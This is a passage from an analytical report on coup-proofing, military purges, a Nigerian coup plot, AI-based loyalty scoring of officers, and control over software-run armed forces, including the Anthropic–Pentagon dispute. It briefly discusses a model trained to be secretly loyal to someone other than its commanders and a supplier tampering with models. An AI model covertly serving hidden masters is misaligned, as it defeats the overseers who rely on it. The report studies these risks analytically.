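Whatever the motive, the purges suggest that vetting had not given Xi the generals he wanted. Xi promoted 35 officers to three-star rank from 2020 onwards, and Lin and colleagues list 29 of them as purged or possibly purged. Zhang's father had been a close friend of Xi's father.

### The cuts in American generals

The United States has also removed many senior officers, in a very different setting. On 5 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to cut at least 20 per cent of active-duty four-star posts, 20 per cent of general officers in the National Guard, and another 10 per cent of generals and admirals across the force. The Department of Defense's *General/Flag Officer Reductions* (2025) states the aim as removing unnecessary layers of command. Hegseth had told senators that the country won the Second World War with seven four-star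 generals and now had 44 (Defense One, 2025). OPB's *Hegseth's plan to cut senior military jobs* (2025) reported that more than 120 posts were at risk, many of them due to go as officers retired, and quoted Hegseth denying that he meant to punish anyone.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics feared a more politicised force, partly because the administration had already fired more than half a dozen top generals. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth said that about one in five generals and admirals had been fired or had their posts cut. He also said that generals who "clung to the woke department" no longer worked there (CBS News, 2026). On the same day he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026).

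Baturo and Olar, writing about autocracies, warn against treating reshuffles and purges as the same thing. We learn little about loyalty when a post is left empty after its holder retires, but firing officers for their outlook is a form of vetting, whatever its purpose. Nothing in the public record suggests that the administration feared a coup, and Sudduth's findings come from dictatorships. Critics worry more about a self-coup, since officers chosen for their agreement with a president might be less willing to refuse an illegal order.

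### The plot against President Tinubu

Nigeria has an unusually detailed record of a plot that failed before it began. Premium Times' *Coup Series Round-Up* (2026) draws on about 7,400 pages of investigators' records, including bank statements, chat messages and hotel receipts. These records are largely the prosecution's version. All six defendants in the civilian trial have pleaded not guilty, and several say they did not make their statements voluntarily.

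The alleged leader, Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, had failed to win promotion to brigadier general in 2023 and again in 2024, and told investigators that the disappointment contributed to his decision. He also complained about insecurity, corruption and soldiers' welfare. According to Premium Times' *Why I Planned Coup Against Tinubu* (2026), he recruited officers who shared these worries. The group had meant to act in 2023 but ran out of money. In 2025 a former minister allegedly sent it nearly a billion naira through a currency dealer.

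Premium Times' *How Police Officer Guarding Villa Gates Scammed Alleged Coup Plotters* (2026) describes how plotters seeking a way into the presidential villa approached Ahmed Ibrahim, a police inspector who guarded its gates. A corporal who had once worked at the villa introduced him to Ma'aji at a Ramadan lecture. At first Ma'aji only wanted help reaching one of the president's aides about his stalled promotion. They shared a meal, then met at a tea spot, and in early August Ma'aji allegedly told him about the coup. Ibrahim allegedly took the plotters' money, helped them inspect the site and gave them false hope of getting in.

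Ibrahim's alleged conduct was bad for both sides. The plotters had paid a guard they could not rely on, and the president had a guard who had heard about a coup and taken money from its planners. The plotters' approach to him began with an ordinary favour, which few colleagues would have thought worth reporting.

The army and the State Security Service, Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency, broke up the plot with a covert operation. Ma'aji came to a barracks on 29 September 2025 believing that the army chief wanted to discuss his promotion, and was arrested during the visit. The authorities first detained 16 officers and had arrested 40 people by February 2026. President Bola Tinubu also replaced his military chiefs. Investigators gathered many of the records after the arrests, so the records show the traces a plot leaves more clearly than how this one was first detected.

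### Watching officers with AI

While soldiers are still human, a ruler could use AI to learn much more about them. An informer hears only what people say nearby, whereas software could search every officer's messages, phone locations and bank transfers. It could flag officers from different units whose phones keep turning up at the same hotel, or a colonel with money he cannot explain. A model could combine such signs into a loyalty score, which the ruler could use to decide whom to promote, rotate or investigate. The United States already runs automated checks on the criminal and financial records of people with security clearances, although the aim is to find security risks in general, not coup plotters.

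Little is known about how accurate a loyalty score could be. Developers need confirmed examples to train and test a model, and the Cline Center lists only 281 coup conspiracies worldwide since 1945. Plots that were never discovered may differ from these. Some of the examples will also be wrong, because governments invent plots and interrogators force confessions. Rulers who use such scores have little reason to publish the errors.

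Even an accurate test for plotters would flag mostly loyal officers, because plotters are rare. If 10 of an army's 10,000 officers are plotting, a test that is right 95 per cent of the time about both plotters and loyal officers would flag about 500 loyal officers and 9 or 10 plotters.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Loyal officers | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
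| All officers | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

On average the test catches nine or ten of the plotters, but it also flags about 500 loyal officers, so only about one in 54 of the people it flags is plotting. For half of them to be plotters, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one loyal officer in a thousand.

A second, equally accurate test of the 509 would leave about 9 plotters and 25 loyal officers, but only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A loyal officer who is angry about a missed promotion might well fail both.

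Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the ruler does with the list. Investigators can work through 509 names far more easily than 10,000. Dismissing everyone on the list would remove a twentieth of the officer corps, and nearly all of those officers would be loyal. The scale of Turkey's dismissals suggests that some rulers would accept that loss. Quietly blocking the officers' promotions would do less visible damage but could turn some of them into plotters, if Ma'aji's account of his own motives is true.

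Plotters would also adapt. They could leave their phones at home, pay in cash and meet in person, as Ma'aji and Ibrahim did in a mosque and at a tea spot. Loyal officers would write more carefully too, which would make the data less informative. Surveillance might still discourage plots even if it identified no one, because approaching a colleague would be riskier.

Introducing the surveillance system could itself provoke a coup. If officers expect it to make a coup much harder soon, their best chance is to act before it works, as with the new rival forces that De Bruin studied. Sudduth's reasoning also applies here, although Sudduth did not study surveillance. A ruler might avoid this danger by introducing surveillance gradually, or after a failed coup.

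The system would also give great power to the people who run it. They could clear a friend, flag a rival or leave their own plot out of the reports, and a ruler who had come to rely on the scores might have no other way to find out.

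## Who controls an armed force that runs on software?

The people who run a loyalty-scoring system would have power over officers' careers, but those who run the software inside weapons and command systems may have power over the force itself. No army is automated enough yet for software to replace ordinary command. But one supplier has already limited where an army at war could operate, and the United States government spent much of 2026 in court against another supplier over who decides what a military AI system may do.

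### How far armies and police have automated

A person steers a remote-controlled weapon and chooses its targets. A supervised weapon can find and attack targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, has worked this way since about 1980. A fully autonomous weapon needs nobody watching. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, since it includes any system that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Officials and experts still dispute where the line falls, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

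Nearly all the drones in Ukraine are remote-controlled. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned systems a year, most of them small aircraft that a pilot flies through a camera. Each still needs at least one human pilot, and some need a crew. AI mainly helps at the end of the flight. If jamming breaks the radio link, the drone can keep heading for the target its pilot chose. A guidance module costs about $300, and AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, remain immature.

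The United States has automated its search for targets more than its weapons. Its Maven system uses AI to pick out possible targets from images and other data. Steckler cites an official's estimate that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a large language model, raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, the military struck more than 13,000 targets, or only about 340 a day. People still approve strikes, but one officer reviewing 5,000 targets a day around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each, so their supervision would mean little unless many people shared the work.

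China publishes few figures. In January 2026 state television showed a test in which one soldier reportedly supervised more than 200 drones. That is far more drones per soldier than anything in Ukraine, but a staged test is weak evidence of what a unit could do against jamming.

Police have automated surveillance much more than the use of force. Many departments use facial recognition, number-plate readers and camera drones, and some Chinese cities have tested patrol robots. Armed police robots are rare and remote-controlled. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a robot that officers steered. San Francisco's city government voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision within about a week, after protests.

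### Six points of control

Control of the software is the power to change, update, unlock or shut down the programs and models that run an automated force. Several organisations usually share this power, and some of them are outside the military.

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | Main power it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to give orders | Commanders, under the head of government | Legal command |
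| Cryptographic keys | A military or signals-intelligence agency | Command and veto |
| Model weights and training | The AI company | Influence over what a model will do or refuse |
| Software updates | The manufacturer or a military programme office | Command and veto |
| Communications links | The military or a commercial network | Mostly veto |
| Hardware supply and repair | Manufacturers and parts makers, often foreign | Slow veto |

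A soldier can recognise a general, or at least ask who is giving the order, but a machine acts on any message that carries the right cryptographic key, a secret number meant to show that the sender is authorised. Someone who steals the key could therefore command a drone with no legal authority. The agency that issues keys, which in the United States is the National Security Agency, can also stop issuing them to a unit whose commander has the legal right to fight.

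A company that trains a model can teach it to refuse certain tasks. In principle, it could also make the model secretly loyal to someone other than the official commanders. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) can keep running it even if the company objects. An army with its own copy therefore depends on the company mainly for the next version.

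Software updates matter because they reach many machines at once. If a manufacturer has permission to update a fleet of drones directly, one engineer could change every drone's list of permitted targets overnight. An officer who wanted the same change from human soldiers would have to persuade or order them unit by unit. Armies can reduce this risk by testing each update before they install it, but testing also delays useful fixes.

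Supplying hardware gives a weaker kind of control, since weapons already delivered keep working until they break or run out. According to Steckler, the substitutes for Chinese parts that America would need to mass-produce autonomous drones do not yet exist. China could therefore slow the production of an American drone force by withholding parts, but it could not stop drones already in flight. Even slowing production may be difficult, because restricted parts can still reach buyers. Investigators have found small computers made by Nvidia, the American chip company, in Russian drones, and Russia gets them through unofficial dealers.

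Greater autonomy changes which of these points matters most. If a drone depends on its pilot, anyone who can break the link between them can stop it, which is why many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable. A drone that navigates and chooses targets on its own would not need the link, so its commander might be unable to call it back. The people who trained its model and approved its software before launch would have more influence over the attack than anyone on the battlefield.

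### Starlink in Ukraine

The best-known case of a supplier limiting a military operation involved Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection before they arrived.

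Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk reported that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters reported that, in a separate incident, Musk ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian advance in the Kherson region in late September 2022, and that troops there lost contact with one another. SpaceX disputed that report.

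Whether Musk had switched the service off or declined to switch it on made no practical difference to the Ukrainians steering the sea drones. He had no command over their forces or access to their weapons, but he could still decide where they could fight, because Ukraine had built its operations on a network whose coverage he controlled and had no comparable substitute.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

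Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had supplied US intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones, but they ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

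In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

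On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for the military to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

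The government's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use a lawful weapon, and that a company nobody elected should not have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, reported that Anthropic wanted officials to call it for permission before making an exception to its limits. That could be unworkable in the middle of an operation. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

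Anthropic's best argument is that it set its limits openly and could not secretly enforce them. It knew Claude's failings better than the Pentagon did, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. If the government can label a supplier a security risk for refusing a contract term, other suppliers will learn to accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

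Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on nearly every claim. Under the law at issue there, a supply-chain risk is the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The court found no evidence that it could. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not reach it, alter it or shut it down. Replacing the model meant training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The court concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment. It noted that,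 the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on a contract.

The Pentagon won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided two to one on 25 September. Under the 2018 law in that case, the danger may come from "any person" who could "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use, and the majority held that this needs no bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its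 views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" should mean deceptive or subversive acts because it appears in the law near words like "sabotage". In her view, the law did not cover a contractor that honestly enforces limits it has stated in advance. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would likewise have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

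The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two laws define the risk differently and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower one. But they disagree about why Hegseth acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case.

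The evidence on control supports Anthropic's position for models already in use and the government's for future ones. The company could not have stopped Claude during a battle, but it could influence what the next Claude would be willing to do. Any company that trains models for an army has the same influence, so replacing Anthropic gives that influence to another supplier. A supplier's agreement to a contract term does not show that it is safe, because a company that planned to tamper with its models would have good reason to accept every term and keep quiet.

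### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that their staff depend on. No company may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although an agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year.

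Trump also gave agencies 120 days to change their buying rules so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from several companies, which reduces the harm any one company can do by withdrawing. The Pentagon had already signed agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

The memorandum sets strict rules for suppliers but is much vaguer about officials. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their staff use AI, and the chain of command is the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". But Trump did not specify which official must approve a change to a fielded system, or require more than one person to agree to it. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. If it works as written, it will remove a supplier's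 veto without adding a new check inside the government, which matters if someone in the chain of command wants to misuse the force.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by two former officials, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Trump has dealt with who controls a deployed system but not with who decides which uses are lawful. He wants Congress to set the limits. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits. He doubts that people will trust this administration to keep its promises of accountability.

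Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to work as intended, operate within a limited area, resist enemy tampering and allow someone to stop them (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He feared that a quick rewrite would weaken testing or commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, though it may have finished one without announcing it.

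### A single command for drones

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston. Combatant commands direct operations, while the Army, Navy and other services normally recruit, train and buy equipment. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command would also have "service-like authorities", so a single four-star officer would have a large say in both buying drones and using them. Special Operations Command already combines the two roles, but for a specialised force.

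Hegseth had begun centralizing control earlier in the year. In July he created the post of manager for unmanned systems, who would report directly to senior leaders (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). Project Agincourt, the team now preparing the command, reports directly to Hegseth. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and its deputy is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

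Other parts of the plan spread control. Hegseth promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). These commands would have their own officers, who could object to an order or report it.

The plan seems likely to spread the use of drones while centralizing control over how they work. Frontline units could have thousands of drones and wide freedom to use them, but all those drones might run software that one headquarters chose and one office updates. An officer who commanded few troops could then affect drones in every service. If each service kept its own software and keys, no single office could do that. Hegseth has not announced who will approve updates or hold the keys, and that may matter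 more for the balance of power inside the military than who commands the drones in battle.

West and Strasiser set the next deadlines in a memorandum of 30 November, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The project was to send instructions to the armed forces by 4 December, including guidance on new careers in robotics, and to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by 31 December. The Pentagon is to give Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin work by 1 October. A new combatant command with these powers needs legislation. But West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so Hegseth could hand over some of the powers before lawmakers had agreed to any.

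## Does coup-proofing weaken an army, and would automation change that?

Coup-proofing usually makes an army worse at fighting other armies, because the skills and freedom that win battles also help officers seize power. Automation would remove part of this weakness, since a ruler could train machines thoroughly without worrying that they would plot together. But a ruler who insisted on approving every strike from the capital would still have a slow force, and it would stop working whenever the enemy jammed its radio links.

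### How fear of a coup changes an army

Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, argues that rulers who face a serious risk of a coup tend to handle promotions, training, command authority and the sharing of information in ways that make their armies fight badly.

| | Army built for foreign war | Army built to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | For competence in battle and exercises | For loyalty, sometimes with a penalty for competence |
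| Training | Frequent and realistic, with large units together | Rare and small, with limits on live fire |
| Command | Commanders in the field decide, under one clear chain | The capital decides, through overlapping chains |
| Information | Units talk to one another and report bad news | Informers watch officers, who hide bad news |

Rulers accept a weaker army because a coup can remove them within hours, while an invasion or an insurgency usually leaves time to respond. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, therefore expects rulers to guard against coups first, even when a foreign enemy is dangerous. Fear of a coup should be strongest where political institutions are weak and the army has a history of conflict with the government.

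Quinlivan thought rulers would want well-trained officers, because experts understand how easily a coup can go wrong. Talmadge disagrees, arguing that training teaches skills soldiers could use against the government and that exercises give officers an excuse to move armed units towards the capital. The cases below support Talmadge's view of what frightened rulers do, but they cannot show that better training would have led to more coups.

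### South Vietnam's best division

North and South Vietnam were both poor, rural, authoritarian states that had recently been French colonies, but they built very different armies. South Vietnam's first president, Ngo Dinh Diem, survived a coup attempt in 1960 and the bombing of his palace by two of his own pilots in 1962. His generals overthrew and killed him in November 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, who led the country from 1965, had taken part in coup plotting himself.

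Both men avoided promoting able officers. Tran Van Don, a former general, said that Thieu "did not want good men in leading military positions" because he feared they would overthrow him. In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of South Vietnam's manoeuvre battalions, the units that do most of the ground fighting, did no training at all, and only 4 per cent trained for a month or more. The United States had made training a priority and paid for it, so a lack of money does not explain why so few battalions trained.

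Diem sent orders straight from the palace to his corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the General Staff. He kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, the marines and the rangers, so that he could call on one force if another rebelled. Commanders often received orders from several authorities at once. A secret party run by Diem's brother had so many informers in the army that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staffs.

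The 1st Division was different. It defended the area nearest North Vietnam, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Thieu gave it to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled commander with little interest in politics, who had shown his loyalty by putting down protests that earlier commanders in the region had supported. Truong chose battalion commanders for their ability and trained the division regularly. Talmadge's dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), covers the same wars as the book and finds that the division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units at Hue in 1968, in Laos in 1971 and during the North's 1972 offensive.

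This comparison within one army is more persuasive than the one between North and South. The North also had experienced units from the war against France and a stronger claim to represent Vietnamese nationalism, either of which might explain some of its success. The 1st Division, by contrast, drew on the same population and supplies as the rest of the Southern army. But it fought no better than other units in 1975, and Talmadge concedes that this is probably the strongest evidence against the theory.

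### Iraq's change of mind

When Saddam Hussein went to war with Iran in 1980, his army was organised to protect him. He had promoted some lieutenant colonels straight to major general, without the commands in which officers normally learn their work. Members of the Popular Army, the ruling party's militia, usually received about two months of instruction. Officers hid defeats because reporting them could mean execution, and senior commanders later said that they often got information from the news media sooner than from their own front-line officers.

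In 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula in southern Iraq. Over the following months Saddam's generals persuaded him that Iraq could not win by sitting in fixed defences. He changed his policies for the Republican Guard, which he was expanding, but left most of the army as it was. He moved outstanding officers into the Guard and removed incompetent relatives and friends. The Guard left the front to practise day and night, including on full-size copies of Iranian positions. Saddam also gave field commanders more control over operations, recalled many of the political officers and rotated commanders less often.

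In the first half of 1988, Iraq regained nearly all the land it had lost in the previous five years, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that August. Iraq had other advantages, including better access to foreign weapons, chemical weapons and some American intelligence. But it had held most of these for years without ending the war, which suggests that the changes in the Guard mattered.

Saddam still worried about coups. Talmadge finds that he created the Special Republican Guard while the Republican Guard was expanding, whereas Quinlivan places its creation after the Gulf War. After the Iran–Iraq War, Saddam dismissed many of the Republican Guard's successful leaders. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) links Iraq's poor performance in 1991 and 2003 to this return to coup-proofing.

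### Tests across many wars

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared battlefield outcomes with how much each side had coup-proofed relative to its opponent. They expected coup-proofing to harm soldiers' leadership and initiative and the coordination between units. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, cites their work as evidence that counterbalancing makes a state less effective in combat, and adds that rival forces take money and equipment away from the regular army.

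Victory in war is a cruder measure of an army than performance in battle, since Germany fought well and lost both world wars, but it is the outcome rulers care about most. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, built a new dataset on civil-military relations in wartime. They found that states that coup-proofed, or gave their armies a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win interstate wars, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. Rulers who fear coups may still differ from other rulers in ways the controls miss, so the case studies remain important for showing how the damage happens.

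### Rulers who avoid the trade-off

Reiter argues in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020) that some rulers can consolidate political control while maximising military power. Talmadge's evidence from North Vietnam also suggests that this is possible. The Communist Party kept control of the army and had political officers in its units, but it let military commanders make combat decisions. Many senior leaders held posts in both the party and the army, so the party had little reason to fear its generals.

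The other cases suggest further conditions. Thieu could risk having a good division because it was far from the capital, and Saddam could risk having a good Guard once he feared Iran more than his own officers. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, also found that the risk of a coup declines during long wars between states, which they attribute to plotters having fewer opportunities. But Saddam took about six years to change course, so rulers may be slow to notice that they have become safer.

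Rulers can also compensate for a weak army instead of repairing it. Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that leaders with coup-proofed armies seek alliances and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when they face foreign threats. Automated forces might become another substitute, and a more tempting one, because a ruler could use them in ordinary fighting.

### What automation does to promotion, training and information

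Where a machine fills a post, the ruler no longer has to choose between a capable officer and a loyal one. The ruler can test several control programs and install the best one in every drone, without weighing family or party ties. But each remaining human commander would control more force, so a nervous ruler would have more reason to choose commanders for loyalty, whatever their ability, and a bad commander of 10,000 drones could do more damage than a bad captain.

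Automation should change training more. Drones can practise together in simulation, with no weapons near the capital and no officers getting to know one another. Engineers can update all the other drones with what one drone's software has learned. Diem or Saddam would have found this attractive, because their armies could have improved without the large exercises they feared.

But simulation cannot replace trials in the field. Waymo, the self-driving car company, has released more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and Steckler notes that nothing similar exists for drones in unfamiliar war zones. Enemies also try to mislead the software. American marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and China is reportedly teaching soldiers to corrupt enemy data. Human commanders also need practice in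 using the machines. A ruler who bought drones and then banned realistic trials would repeat Saddam's early mistake of trusting weapons to make up for poor training.

Automation would let information flow more easily, because fear of execution doesn't affect a drone's loss reports and drones can share sensor data with no risk of a plot among them. A ruler could therefore allow the contact between units that Thieu's government tried to suppress. Officers who fear punishment could still alter summaries of the reports, so the ruler would need access to the original records. Jamming can also block reports, which leaves the government uninformed when the fighting is at its worst.

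### Central approval under jamming

Automation helps least with command, because the ruler wants to approve every attack but the forces need to act quickly and without a radio link.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones at enemy vehicles and 75 reach their targets, the middle of Steckler's range for drones with AI-assisted navigation. Under one design, an official in the capital must approve each strike by radio when the drone reaches its target. Under the other, the official approves the whole attack before launch, and the drones act alone unless they receive an order to stop. The remaining numbers are invented. A message gets through 95 per cent of the time in normal conditions and 20 per cent under jamming.

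| Strikes carried out | Approval for each strike | Approval before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack goes ahead, no jamming | 71 | 75 |
| Attack goes ahead, jamming | 15 | 75 |
| Capital cancels after launch, no jamming | 0 | 4 |
| Capital cancels after launch, jamming | 0 | 60 |

Without jamming, the two designs produce similar results. Under jamming, the design that requires approval for each strike loses about four-fifths of its attacks. The drones that act alone keep fighting, but they also carry out 60 strikes that the capital no longer wants. If an officer who had joined a coup launched those strikes at the presidential palace, they could bring down the ruler.

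Approving each strike is also slow. If the 75 drones arrived within ten minutes, one official would have eight seconds for each. More officials would help, but each would be another person whom plotters could recruit. Plotters could also jam the capital's signals themselves, stopping every loyal drone that was waiting for permission to fire.

The example uses a favourable figure for drones that act alone, because the 75 comes from drones whose pilots had already chosen the target. Steckler adds that the precision of these strikes remains low. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and more capable models that can reason about a scene take too long to decide. A drone may have to tell a working tank from one that is already destroyed, or a soldier from a civilian, and it would make more mistakes of this kind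 if nobody checked its choices.

As Ukraine shows, jamming pushes armies to move control of drones away from a distant headquarters, either to a pilot at the front or to software on board. Many drones use fibre-optic cables, which protect them from jamming but keep their pilots near the fighting. On others, guidance software takes over if the radio link breaks. Some drones also navigate without satellite signals, by tracking their own motion or comparing camera images with maps, although image-based navigation works better at high altitude than for the small, low-flying drones that do much of the fighting.

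They have not yet removed the pilot. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes. The war is therefore good evidence that depending on a long-distance link is a weakness, but much weaker evidence that drones would fight well without a pilot.

As a compromise, a ruler might set limits on a drone before launch. The drone could attack only inside a marked area during the next hour, with no need for a link during the flight. The ruler could require approval for every strike near the capital and allow more freedom at the front, much as Thieu gave the distant 1st Division better officers and training. But that division would have had to travel a long way to threaten Saigon, whereas an officer who controlled the drones' software could remove their limits in minutes, unless the change needed several people's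 approval.

### Has the dilemma moved from officers to suppliers?

If software does more of the fighting, a ruler may worry less about talented generals and more about the companies that write the software. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, examine the relationship between the government and such companies in the United States. Governments want expert companies because they produce better technology, but these companies are hard to control. They may put in too little effort, or develop or use the technology in ways the government opposes, for example by letting it reach a rival state. Strict control, however, discourages or excludes some of the expertise the government wants.

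Johansen and Kruck expect governments to choose a method of control based on how fast the technology is changing and how intensely states are competing.

| Technological change | Competition between states | Expected method of control |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Work with companies and pool abilities |
| Strong | Moderate | Rely on voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts |
| Moderate | Strong | Build the technology inside the state |
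| Strong | Strong | Impose binding rules, monitoring and penalties |

They argue that the United States has gone through all four in recent decades without settling on any, because each leaves officials dissatisfied with either the technology or their control over it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which came after their article, fits the last row, since the penalties also meant phasing out a model the military was using.

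Depending on an AI company resembles the old dilemma of depending on a general. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general is dangerous partly because he knows more about the threat than the ruler does. An AI company likewise knows more about its system than the government buying it does. A more skilled company could also hide tampering better, just as a more skilled officer could plan a better coup. A ruler who feared suppliers might choose a loyal but mediocre one, as Saddam once did with officers.

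The differences are large, however. A supplier has no troops outside the palace, and it can usually gain more from future contracts than from overthrowing its customer. The ruler can also buy from several companies and keep copies of their models, which is impossible with a general. Johansen and Kruck limit their claim to advanced democracies and do not study coups. Nobody has tested whether it applies to a dictator who fears his own army.

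Officers would remain part of the problem, because people would still command the drones, set their limits and approve their updates. A ruler would have to trust those people as well as the supplier. Automation therefore seems to reduce the number of officers in the army while extending the ruler's dilemma to more people outside it.

How badly this weakens an army would depend largely on whether the state can judge software for itself. Testers can run a copy of a model through thousands of trials before anyone uses it in battle, whereas a ruler may learn how good a general is only during a war. But the state needs its own experts to design those trials and understand the results. If a ruler drives them away because they seem disloyal, he will again have to choose suppliers on trust.

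## Does ethnic stacking still matter when the enforcers are machines?

Rulers who cannot judge officers' loyalty often fill key military posts with members of their own ethnic group, a practice called ethnic stacking. Rulers who do this tend to stay in power longer, but building such an army can provoke coups, and shutting other groups out makes rebellion more likely. With an automated force, a ruler could do without soldiers from their own group. But the ruler would still need trustworthy people to control the machines, and the excluded groups would still have reasons to rebel.

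### The coup–civil war trap

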